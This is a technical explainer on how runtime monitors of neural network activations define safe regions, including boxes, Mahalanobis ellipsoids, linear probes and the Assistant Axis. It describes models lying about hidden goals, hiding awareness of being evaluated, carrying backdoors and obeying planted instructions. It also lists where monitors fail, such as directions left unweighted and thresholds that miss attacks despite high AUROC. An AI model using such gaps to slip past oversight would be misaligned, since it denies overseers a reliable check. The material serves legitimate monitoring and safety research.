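# Learned versus a priori safe regions in runtime monitors of neural network activations

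## What is a safe region in a monitor that reads activations?

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives, and the last layer produces the output, such as a label for an image, a command for a motor or the next word of a text. An activation is the list, or vector, that a layer between the input and the output computes for a given input. An activation monitor is a program that reads activations while the network runs, computes a score from them and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The monitor's safe region is the set of activations that don't raise an alarm.

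The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the purpose of monitoring as detecting concerning behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review. Whether an activation monitor does this depends on where its safe region ends. Engineers can draw the boundary around recorded examples or set it beforehand from a rule, a physical limit or a proven property. Most real monitors combine the two methods.

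### Activations, and why anyone reads them

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a network with L layers as a composition of functions, f = f^L ∘ … ∘ f^1. For an input x, the activation at layer l is the output of the first l functions, h = f^l(…f^1(x)). Each number in h is the value of one neuron. In the simplest networks, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers and then applies a function such as max(0, z), which changes −1 to 0 and leaves 2.5 as it is.

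A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector per token at every layer. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, each vector holds roughly 3,000 to 8,000 numbers (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026, *GAVEL*). Nobody can interpret these numbers by looking at them, so Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) trained a pair of language models to translate activations into sentences and back.

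The output text is much easier to read than activations, so the case for reading activations depends on their containing something the text lacks. That may be what a model represents but doesn't say. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated and did not mention it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharper test, using two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. One model's denial is true and the other's is a lie. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell from the text which model is lying. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

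Another reason to read activations, and probably the one that matters most in deployment, is that it takes little extra computation. The network has already computed its activations, so the monitor adds only its own arithmetic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a simple probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion. The Sing Team at Ant Group measured less than 0.5% extra serving cost for its own monitors in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026).

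Activations are also available before the model writes the first word of its answer, so a monitor can block the answer before anyone sees it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of probes for false answers, treats this as the main advantage of probes, because the model's output confidence detected false answers as well as or better than probes did in every model above 410 million parameters.

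There is also the theoretical objection that an activation is a deterministic function of the input and the network's weights, so it contains no information that the two together lack. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states this as a ceiling, since an ideal observer who has the input and the weights learns nothing more from the activation. Real observers are not ideal, however, and a small probe may find information in the activation h that a small text classifier would miss. The ceiling is also consistent with the experiment with the two denials, because the difference there lay in the weights, which a reader of transcripts never sees.

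In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much monitors gain from reading the activations of the original run. Their monitors had to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some read activations from the original run, while others read activations from the same model as it processed a paraphrased, reformatted or re-prompted copy of the conversation. The copies recovered most of the performance, and the original run added at most 0.014 over the best copy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the control monitors also read activations, the result weakens the idea that the original computation leaves a unique trace more than it weakens activation monitoring.

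### What happens at run time

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical monitor, which Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. For each token, the monitor takes the activation h at one layer in the middle of the model and computes a score s(h), which in the simplest version is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. It then combines the token scores into one score for the whole prompt and compares that with a threshold τ. If the prompt's score is above τ, the system no longer handles the prompt as usual.

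A monitor can fail because of how it combines token scores. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 belong to a harmful request and score +4, while the rest score −1. The mean is −0.9 and the maximum is +4, so with τ = 0, a monitor that takes the maximum raises an alarm and one that averages does not. But with the maximum, a single outlier token can trigger a false alarm on a harmless prompt. Many monitors therefore use a running average, e_t = α·s(h_t) + (1 − α)·e_{t−1}, which smooths out isolated spikes and requires storing only one number between tokens.

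The monitor can respond with a refusal or a referral. In the system built by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe screens all traffic and sends any exchange that scores too high to a second classifier, which uses more compute. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0 of the company's internal monitoring, below a model that reviews transcripts, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and people.

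A more ambitious response is to move the activation. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) look for the nearest vector inside the safe region and replace the current one with it before the model continues. On three language models, this cut the success rate of attacks well below that of most rival defences, and the models kept their scores on a general knowledge test. But a monitor may be unable to repair a problem it can detect. In *Detection Without Correction*, steering the activations did not correct false answers in any of the seven models tested.

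### The region as a set

With a score and a threshold in hand, the safe region has a short definition:

R = {h : s(h) ≤ τ}

The monitor raises an alarm if and only if the activation is outside R. If the monitor combines scores over many tokens, h stands for the whole sequence of vectors and the definition stays the same. Raising τ enlarges the region. "Safe" here means only that the monitor raises no alarm, so a harmful request whose activation lands inside R goes through.

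The form of s determines the region's shape. If s is a weighted sum, the boundary is flat, and everything on one side of it counts as safe. Chen and colleagues use several flat boundaries, φ_k·h ≤ ξ_k for k = 1 to K, and an activation must satisfy all of them. (They first pass h through a small trained layer, omitted here.) To fit this to the definition, let s(h) be the largest of the differences φ_k·h − ξ_k and set τ = 0. The result is a polytope, a many-sided solid in a space of thousands of dimensions. Some papers, such as *BarrierSteer* (2026), reverse the sign and require the function to stay above its threshold, but the set is of the same type.

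### Counting the errors

Take an invented monitor that has seen 10,000 benign cases and 100 harmful ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that trigger an alarm, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that trigger one, here 1%. This pair of rates is the monitor's operating point, and it changes with the threshold τ. Even at these rates, 100 of the 180 alarms are false because benign cases are so much more common than harmful ones.

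Papers often report AUROC instead, which involves no threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of the harmful case and S⁻ that of the benign one. This is a measure of ranking, and a high value is compatible with a useless alarm. Imagine that one benign case in ten outscores every harmful case, and that the other nine score below all of them. AUROC is then 0.90. Yet any threshold strict enough to keep false positives at 5% lies somewhere inside that top tenth of benign cases, and the monitor catches nothing.

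Gao saw something similar when testing a monitor on an agent whose tools returned text with planted instructions. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but at the threshold Gao had set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted text. The sample is small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. But zero out of 38 is unlikely to be chance, so a monitor's AUROC alone is not enough reason to deploy it.

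Both rates also depend on the data, so they can change under distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it meets in use. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts and averaged its token scores. It missed 13.7% of short attack prompts, but 99.1% of attacks placed in a very long prompt full of computer code, as one would expect when the average includes many more harmless tokens. Using a running average instead reduced the miss rate on long attacks to 1.7%, but the false positive rate on long benign prompts was 13.6%, compared with 0.5% for the plain mean.

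### Four choices behind every monitor

The designer of an activation monitor has to choose which features it reads, what shape the safe region has, where its boundary lies, and what the monitor does when an activation crosses that boundary. The designer can learn each of these from data or fix it in advance.

Kramár and colleagues picked the monitor's features by hand, taking them from a middle layer. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared types of internal vector and used one with an average true positive rate of 95.5% over another with 82.3%. Chen and colleagues trained an extra layer to extract features. Even the hand-picked layer is less a priori than it seems, because the network's training, rather than an engineer, determined what its neurons represent.

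The shape is more often a human decision. A designer who chooses a linear probe commits to a flat boundary before seeing any data. But Kramár and colleagues also ran an automated search that proposed new probe designs and selected among them by error rate, so in that case the shape also depended on data.

Boundaries usually combine a number chosen in advance with one measured from data. To compare classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set each one's refusal rate at 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then found the threshold that produced this rate. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, then chose the τ with the lowest weighted error on the validation data.

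The operator usually sets the response as a matter of policy, but parts of it can be fitted to data. Kramár and colleagues used data to set the band of uncertain scores that a larger language model should re-examine, and Chen and colleagues' method makes corrections toward a learned region.

"Learned" and "a priori" are the ends of a scale, and a single monitor can sit at different points on it for different design choices. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) cites the slogan "data is the new specification", which describes the situation fairly well. Where nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, a collection of labelled images has to take the place of a written requirement.

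### Three kinds of region

Sorting monitors by where their boundaries come from is still useful, as long as the labels do not imply that every boundary is purely learned or purely a priori.

A benign-fitted region comes only from activations recorded during acceptable behaviour, so the builder needs no harmful examples. The simplest example is the box that Cheng and colleagues describe. The builder runs the network on approved data, records the smallest and largest value of each neuron, and extends this range by a small margin δ on both sides. If a neuron ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 and δ is 0.1, its permitted interval is 0.1 to 3.2, and a value of 3.5 in use raises an alarm. Related statistical methods measure how far an activation lies from the average activation, for instance by the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how neurons vary together.

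A label-fitted region is learned from examples of both safe and unsafe activations. Kramár and colleagues' probe is one example. People labelled prompts as attacks or as harmless, and training adjusted the probe's weights to separate the two groups' scores as well as possible. Chen and colleagues' polytope is also label-fitted, even though it is defined geometrically.

A specified, or "a priori", region has a boundary that someone sets in advance. Rozenfeld and colleagues do this by writing rules over named concepts. Under their phishing rule, the system refuses if the model is creating content and is also directing someone to click, to grant something or to give personal information. Anyone can read that rule, dispute it or change it without retraining anything. However, the rule relies on concept detectors, which are probes that each recognise one named concept, and Rozenfeld and colleagues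 trained these on sets of example sentences. The boundary is therefore set in advance in terms of concepts, but its location in activation space is learned.

The differences between the kinds of safe region matter once a monitor is deployed. They affect whether an alarm on an unfamiliar input indicates danger or only novelty, and how many benign users the monitor stops for each harmful one it catches. They also affect what happens to the region when the developer updates the model and every activation shifts a little, and whether someone who knows about the monitor can find a harmful input whose activation stays inside R. Finally, they affect whether anyone can prove something about what the network will do as long as its activations remain in the region.

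## How is a safe region fitted to benign activations alone?

A benign-fitted region is built from a finite set of recorded activations, and a new benign input will almost never produce exactly the same activation as one of them. The region therefore has to include some of the space around and between the recorded points, and methods differ mainly in how they fill that space. Enlarging the region reduces false alarms on ordinary inputs but admits more activations that no benign input has produced.

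### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, kept one bit per neuron. They worked with layers that apply max(0, z), where a neuron is either on (above zero) or off:

p_i = 1 if h_i > 0, otherwise 0

The monitor for a class c starts from the set Z_c of patterns that correctly classified training images of that class produced. In use, the network names a class, and the monitor raises an alarm if the current pattern is missing from that class's set. To widen the set, the engineer chooses a tolerance γ and adds every pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ neurons. The number of differing neurons is the Hamming distance H:

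Z_c^γ = {p : H(p, q) ≤ γ for some q in Z_c}

If the only recorded pattern is 001, then γ = 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. The set grows quickly on larger layers. With 21 neurons and γ = 3, a single recorded pattern gives a set of 1,562 patterns (1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330), out of about 2.1 million possible.

In the best-known result from this work, on German traffic signs, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka built a monitor for the stop sign that reads a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. They then widened its safe region step by step.

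| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network had misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The network's error rate was only 3.27%, so the unwidened monitor flagged about ten times as many images as there were errors. Multiplying the columns shows that widening from γ = 0 to γ = 3 cut false alarms from about 30 per 100 images to about 2, while the monitor still flagged three quarters of the errors it had flagged before. The tradeoff was worse for handwritten digits, where going from γ = 0 to γ = 2 reduced the share of the network's errors that the monitor flagged from about 69% to 16%.

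The patterns come from good behaviour alone, but to choose γ, the width of the region, the engineer needs a validation set on which the network's mistakes are known.

Storing the patterns was the other difficulty. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues used binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that represent a set of bit patterns and allow fast lookup. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. A later method, which Cheng and colleagues describe in their 2023 tutorial, keeps the patterns as plain arrays on a graphics processor and compares a new pattern with all of them in parallel.

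### Boxes

An on/off pattern treats a neuron at 0.01 and a neuron at 10 as the same. A box, with its interval for each neuron, keeps the magnitudes. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, fitted several boxes to each class. They grouped the class's activations into clusters of nearby points, adding clusters until another one brought little improvement, and then computed a box for each cluster C:

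B_C = [L_1, U_1] × … × [L_d, U_d], where L_i and U_i are the minimum and maximum of h_i over C

An activation is safe if it lies in at least one box for the class the network predicted. Each box takes 2d numbers to store, however many examples went into it, and no activation used to build it can trigger an alarm.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives a small example that shows why clustering matters. It has five points, two at the lower right, (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2), and three at the left, (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5). One box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 on the first axis and from 0.2 to 1.0 on the second, and most of it is empty. Separate boxes for the two groups cover an eighth of that area. But clustering can go too far, because the box for a cluster with a single member contains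 only that member.

Wu and colleagues also fitted boxes to activations from misclassified inputs, and their monitor outputs "uncertain" when an activation falls in both kinds of box. Because this method uses known errors, the resulting region is no longer fitted to benign activations alone.

In one of Henzinger and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, enlarging every box by 9% removed all the false alarms. They also tried octagons, which add diagonal limits for every pair of neurons, but plain boxes on four layers caught more unfamiliar inputs with fewer false alarms and needed 2 seconds of computation instead of 121.

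The hard edge of a box is a problem in wide layers. Suppose a benign input pushes any given neuron outside its interval once in a thousand times, independently of the others. With 4,000 neurons, about 98% of benign inputs would violate at least one interval. Real neurons are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but some tolerance is clearly necessary. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, count the violations and take the best-fitting box:

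s(h) = min over boxes C of the number of neurons i with h_i outside [L_{C,i}, U_{C,i}]

The threshold on s then sets how many violations the monitor forgives.

Extending the boxes to summaries of earlier layers gave mixed results. On a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, adding four earlier layers raised AUROC from 0.835 to 0.899 for images from very different collections, such as handwritten digits and textures. For photographs that resembled the training data but showed other kinds of object, AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.762. An engineer with only benign recordings cannot measure this trade-off, because that requires examples of what the monitor should catch.

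### The Gaussian fit

A box also doesn't capture how neurons vary together. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and each has the interval [−2, 2]. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both lie in the box, but the first is ordinary and the second is very unusual, because the features usually rise and fall together.

The Gaussian method fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations and measures distance relative to its spread. For each class c it computes the mean activation μ_c. It then pools the deviations from these means into one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together:

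Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (h_i − μ_c)(h_i − μ_c)ᵀ

The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

s(h) = min over c of √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

The region is a union of ellipsoids, one per class, and a higher threshold enlarges them all. The example has one class with mean zero, so the squared distance of a point (a, b) from the mean is (a² + b² − 1.8ab)/0.19.

| Point | In the box? | Squared distance | Distance |
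|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | Yes | 0.45/0.19 ≈ 2.37 | 1.5 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | Yes | 8.55/0.19 = 45 | 6.7 |

In a two-dimensional Gaussian, 99% of points lie within a distance of about 3.0, so a monitor with that threshold accepts the first point and flags the second.

The difference comes from the inverse of Σ. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where both features rise together and 0.1 across it, so a step across the diagonal adds 19 times as much to the squared distance as an equal step along it. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) identifies this heavy weighting of low-variance directions as a reason the method depends so much on the geometry of the activations.

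When there are fewer recordings than neurons, the benign data have no variance in some directions, so Σ has no inverse. According to *Igeood* (2022), the usual remedy is a pseudo-inverse, which gives those directions zero weight. An activation can then move any distance along them without changing its score.

According to *Igeood*, the original 2018 detector by Lee and colleagues combined scores from several layers, using weights that a small classifier learned from both familiar and out-of-distribution examples. The final boundary therefore depended on examples of what to reject, even though the ellipsoids came from ordinary training data.

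*Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) describes the assumption that activations are Gaussian as a reasonable approximation, since estimating a full density in so many dimensions is intractable. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) tested the assumption and found that real activations violate it, most clearly in the lengths of the activation vectors, which distorted the distances. To correct this, it divides every vector by its length, both when fitting the region and when scoring new inputs. *MahaVar* (2026), another variant, builds on the same class means and shared covariance.

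In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues recommend setting limits with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, instead of assuming a Gaussian. This makes the limits much wider for the same guaranteed coverage. For a single neuron, three standard deviations cover 99.7% of a Gaussian, but Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 89%, and a guarantee of 99.7% needs about 18 standard deviations.

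### Nearest neighbours and local outliers

A nearest-neighbour monitor makes no assumption about shape. It keeps the benign activations themselves and scores a new one by its distance to the k-th closest:

s(h) = ‖h − h_(k)‖

The region consists of every point with at least k recorded activations within distance τ, so a larger τ widens it. Such a region can follow a curved or scattered cloud of points that an ellipsoid would fit badly. However, Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that the monitor has to store and search its reference set, which grows with the data.

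A single τ also fits badly when some benign activations are tightly packed and others are sparse. Suppose neighbours are typically 0.1 apart in one cluster and 1 apart in another. A threshold of 1.2 suits the sparse cluster, but it also accepts a point 0.5 away from the dense one, which is five times the normal spacing there. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing densities:

LOF(h) = (average density around h's neighbours) / (density around h)

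Density here is roughly the inverse of the average distance to the k nearest points. A score near 1 is normal, and the point beside the dense cluster scores about 5. Researchers have used this score and the Mahalanobis distance to look for anomalies in language models with planted quirks.

Storage needs differ greatly. The next table compares them for an assumed layer of 512 neurons and 50,000 benign activations in ten classes, with 70 boxes per class.

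| Region | What the monitor stores | What widens the region |
|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns | Up to 25.6 million bits, before compression | A larger tolerance γ |
| Boxes | About 717,000 limits | Wider intervals, fewer clusters or more forgiven violations |
| Gaussian | About 267,000 numbers (means and covariance) | A larger distance threshold |
| Nearest neighbours | 25.6 million numbers | A larger distance threshold |

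### One direction in a language model: the Assistant Axis

The image classifiers above have a fixed list of classes, and activations within a class tend to be similar. A chatbot has no such list, and its activations vary with the subject and wording of the conversation. A region that covers all this variation may be a poor indicator of whether the model is behaving well.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction that tracks the character a model is playing. In ordinary chats, the directions that distinguish characters explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

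They found the axis by comparison. With the help of another language model, they listed 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and an oracle, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, then answered 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per character. The models also answered the same questions as their usual selves. A judge model removed answers in which the character didn't come through, and Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector per character. The axis v at each layer is a difference of means:

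v = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the character vectors)

As a check, they computed the direction along which the character vectors differ most. Its cosine similarity to v was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models (1 would mean the same direction). The evaluator and the consultant were near one end of this direction, and the ghost and the bard were near the other.

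The projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far an activation h lies toward the Assistant end, and the safe region contains every activation with ⟨h, v⟩ ≥ τ. This fits the general definition of a safe region with s(h) = −⟨h, v⟩. To set τ, Lu and colleagues computed projections for 912,000 samples, including both default and role-played answers. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving ability.

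Role-played answers helped set both the axis and the percentiles, and a test of harmful answers determined which percentile to use, so the region is not fitted to benign activations alone.

Activation capping moves any activation that falls below the floor back up to it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ = 5. An activation with projection 7 is unchanged, because the minimum is 0. An activation with projection 2 has 3v added to it, which raises its projection to 5 and leaves its components orthogonal to v unchanged. Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token and simultaneously at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

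They tested it with 1,100 prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the work gives a lower figure, "roughly 50%".

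Even a 60% reduction from those starting rates would leave about a quarter to a third of the attacks successful. The 60% figure may be optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor based on how they performed against this kind of attack.

The cap may change ordinary conversation more often than Anthropic suggests when it describes the method as light-touch and says it leaves most behaviour untouched. Lu and colleagues report that the 25th percentile, where the floor is set, is close to the average projection of normal Assistant answers. If those answers are spread evenly around their average, roughly half fall below the floor and the cap moves them. The test scores suggest that these small corrections do little harm, but an alarm at the same floor would go off constantly.

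A low projection is also an imperfect sign of danger. When Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a character and then sent it a harmful request, the projection during the role-play correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In simulated conversations, projections fell when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature, whereas coding and writing tasks kept the model close to its usual character. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages.

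### A second model as the reference

The floor on the Assistant Axis is the same for every prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) instead estimates what the activation should be for each prompt. It targets a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger.

They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Training minimises the squared differences, summed over layers l and averaged over prompts x:

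Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x) − h_l^sus(x)‖²

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal computation without the hidden part. The score of a new prompt is the remaining disagreement, either as a distance or as an angle:

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^ref(x), h_l^sus(x))]

A high score means the suspect model has processed the prompt in a way the reference model never learned. The safe region for each prompt is a neighbourhood of the reference model's activations on that prompt, so its centre changes with the prompt. The monitor stores an entire second model instead of limits or means.

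In eight models with backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored on average 7 to 205 standard deviations above a benign baseline. One model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter also scored about 6 standard deviations above the baseline. In six of the eight models, harmless prompts close to the trigger scored above the level that marks the top 5% of a normal distribution. This spillover is useful to the human auditor whom Haselhorst and colleagues have in mind, because it points to a trigger that nobody knew to look for, but it would cause false alarms in a runtime monitor.

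Some hidden behaviours were less visible, such as political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where censored topics scored less than one standard deviation above the baseline. Two models with different training also differ for harmless reasons, for instance in when they refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models of seven to nine billion parameters and used the method for offline audits. Running it on live traffic would mean processing every prompt with a second model of similar size, which would lose much of the compute saved by reading activations.

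### Progress in a robot's activations

Robots offer a cheap kind of benign data, since a successful run supplies its own labels. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, used this to monitor π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. If a successful run lasts T steps, the fraction of the task remaining at step t is

ζ_t = 1 − t/T

They fitted a linear probe, ζ̂ = w·h + b, to predict this fraction from the activation, using only successful runs. In use, the monitor compares the prediction with the fraction that should remain according to the clock, where μ_T is the average length of a successful run:

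s_t = ζ̂_t − (1 − t/μ_T)

If successful runs average 100 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. A probe reading of 0.7 at that step gives a score of 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm once the score passes a threshold. Bhardwaj and colleagues set the threshold on successful runs held back from training, so this region is benign-fitted in the strict sense.

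In simulation, the progress probe separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.909. The best competitor, a classifier that had also trained on 300 failed runs, reached 0.930. On tasks absent from their training data, the probe scored 0.900 and the classifier 0.896. These results suggest that leaving failed runs out of training lowered performance only slightly, at least as measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

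The difference was larger at a false positive rate of 5%, where the progress probe caught 64% of failures by the end of a run and the classifier caught 77%. By the halfway point, the probe had caught only 19% and the classifier only 8%.

On a real robot arm, the AUROC for telling failed moments from normal ones was 0.78 overall, ranging across six tasks from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. A value below 0.5 means that failures tended to look more normal than successes. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans take up so little of the image that the activations barely change. The results are noisy because each task had only 20 runs, and the pouring task scored 0.84 when the probe had trained on other tasks. The schedule is also a limitation, because a robot can spill beans while staying on time, and a slow but careful run can look like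 a failure.

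## How is a safe region learned from labelled safe and unsafe examples?

With labelled examples of safe and unsafe activations, the builder of a monitor can look for what separates the two groups and ignore most of the safe group's shape. In language models, a single direction in activation space is often enough to separate them. A monitor fitted only to safe activations has to enclose them on every side, because its data doesn't show where the unsafe ones lie. But a region learned from labelled examples depends on which harms were collected and how they were labelled.

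### The linear probe

The simplest label-fitted monitor is a linear probe, which scores an activation with a weighted sum:

z(h) = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight per neuron and b is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, turns the score into a probability that the activation is unsafe:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(h)))

A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. With y_i = 1 for examples labelled unsafe and 0 for safe ones, training looks for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss, usually with a penalty on large weights:

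−(1/N) Σ_i [y_i ln p(h_i) + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p(h_i))] + λ‖w‖²

An unsafe example adds 0.13 to the sum if p = 0.88 and 2.1 if p = 0.12, so confident mistakes add the most. Each training step adds to w a small multiple of every unsafe activation whose p is too low and subtracts a small multiple of every safe activation whose p is too high.

*The cognitive companion* (2026) uses such probes to detect degraded reasoning in AI agents from activations of 2,560 numbers. With that many weights, a probe can reproduce any labelling of up to 2,561 examples, even a random one, barring coincidences such as duplicates. The penalty and a test on held-out examples guard against such accidental fits.

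The safe region of a linear probe is

R = {h : w·h + b ≤ τ}

This flat-sided region is a half-space. For two neurons with w = (2, 0), b = −3 and τ = 0, the probe flags any activation whose first number exceeds 1.5, whatever the second number is. An activation of (1, 1000) therefore passes, even if no labelled example had a second number above 5.

The probe is closely related to the Gaussian fit. If safe and unsafe activations are each Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the probe's best weights are w = Σ⁻¹(μ_unsafe − μ_safe), which is the difference between the two means adjusted for how the neurons vary together. The Assistant Axis is a difference of means without that adjustment.

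A single direction in a model's activations can separate safe from unsafe examples well. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models*, find the layer where safe and unsafe concepts are easiest to separate and show that a linear classifier is enough to separate them there. Their tests cover fields from law to social media and 16 languages besides English. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fits probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign answers with a hinge loss, which drops to zero once an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin. On held-out answers, these probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89 for harmfulness in two models, and similar probes reached 0.99 for instructed dishonesty in a third.

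### The labels are the specification

The meaning of "unsafe" comes only from the labels y_i, not from the probe's formula. Whoever assigns the labels therefore specifies what counts as unsafe one example at a time, usually without stating a rule.

Sometimes the labelling rule is a single cutoff. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), a judge scores each answer for harmfulness, and the probe treats a score of 3 or more as "harmful". Moving the cutoff to 4 would relabel some harmful examples as harmless and shift the boundary, even with the same activations. The choice of cutoff is a policy decision, which would be easy to dispute in a written rule but is much harder to notice in a trained w.

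The labels can also come from another model. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) labels answers with a classifier from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests and attacks. The monitor therefore learns that classifier's criteria for harm, including its mistakes.

Labels are usually coarser than activations, because a person or a classifier judges a whole answer while the monitor reads one activation per token. Tran and colleagues give every token the label of its answer, so the opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe even if they would be harmless elsewhere. They justify this by noting that an activation summarises all the text so far and not just the current word, but the early tokens come before most of the harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a loss that gives the most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful,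 which penalises the probe less for failing to flag every word of a harmful exchange.

Copying labels to tokens also makes a dataset look larger than it is. Tran and colleagues obtained about 2.75 million labelled activations per model from 320 harmful behaviours, each tried with nine attack methods. Only 3.6% of the activations were unsafe in Llama 2 7B, compared with 54% in Ministral 8B, because the attacks succeeded far more often on Ministral. A builder who chooses the requests therefore still can't control how many unsafe examples they produce.

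A probe may do badly because the model's activations contain too little of the relevant information, even when the labels are consistent enough to learn from. On BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers that people labelled in 14 categories of harm, Chen and colleagues classified misinformation with 72% to 76% accuracy and animal abuse with about 93%. People disagree more about misinformation, so inconsistent labels could explain the gap. But *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) reached about 95% on misinformation with Qwen3.5 9B, compared with 69% to 73% with the much smaller Qwen2 1.5B. Labels too inconsistent to learn would have held back both models. The more likely explanation is that the smaller model's activations contain less of the relevant information.

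### The Safety Polytope: the argument for many flat boundaries

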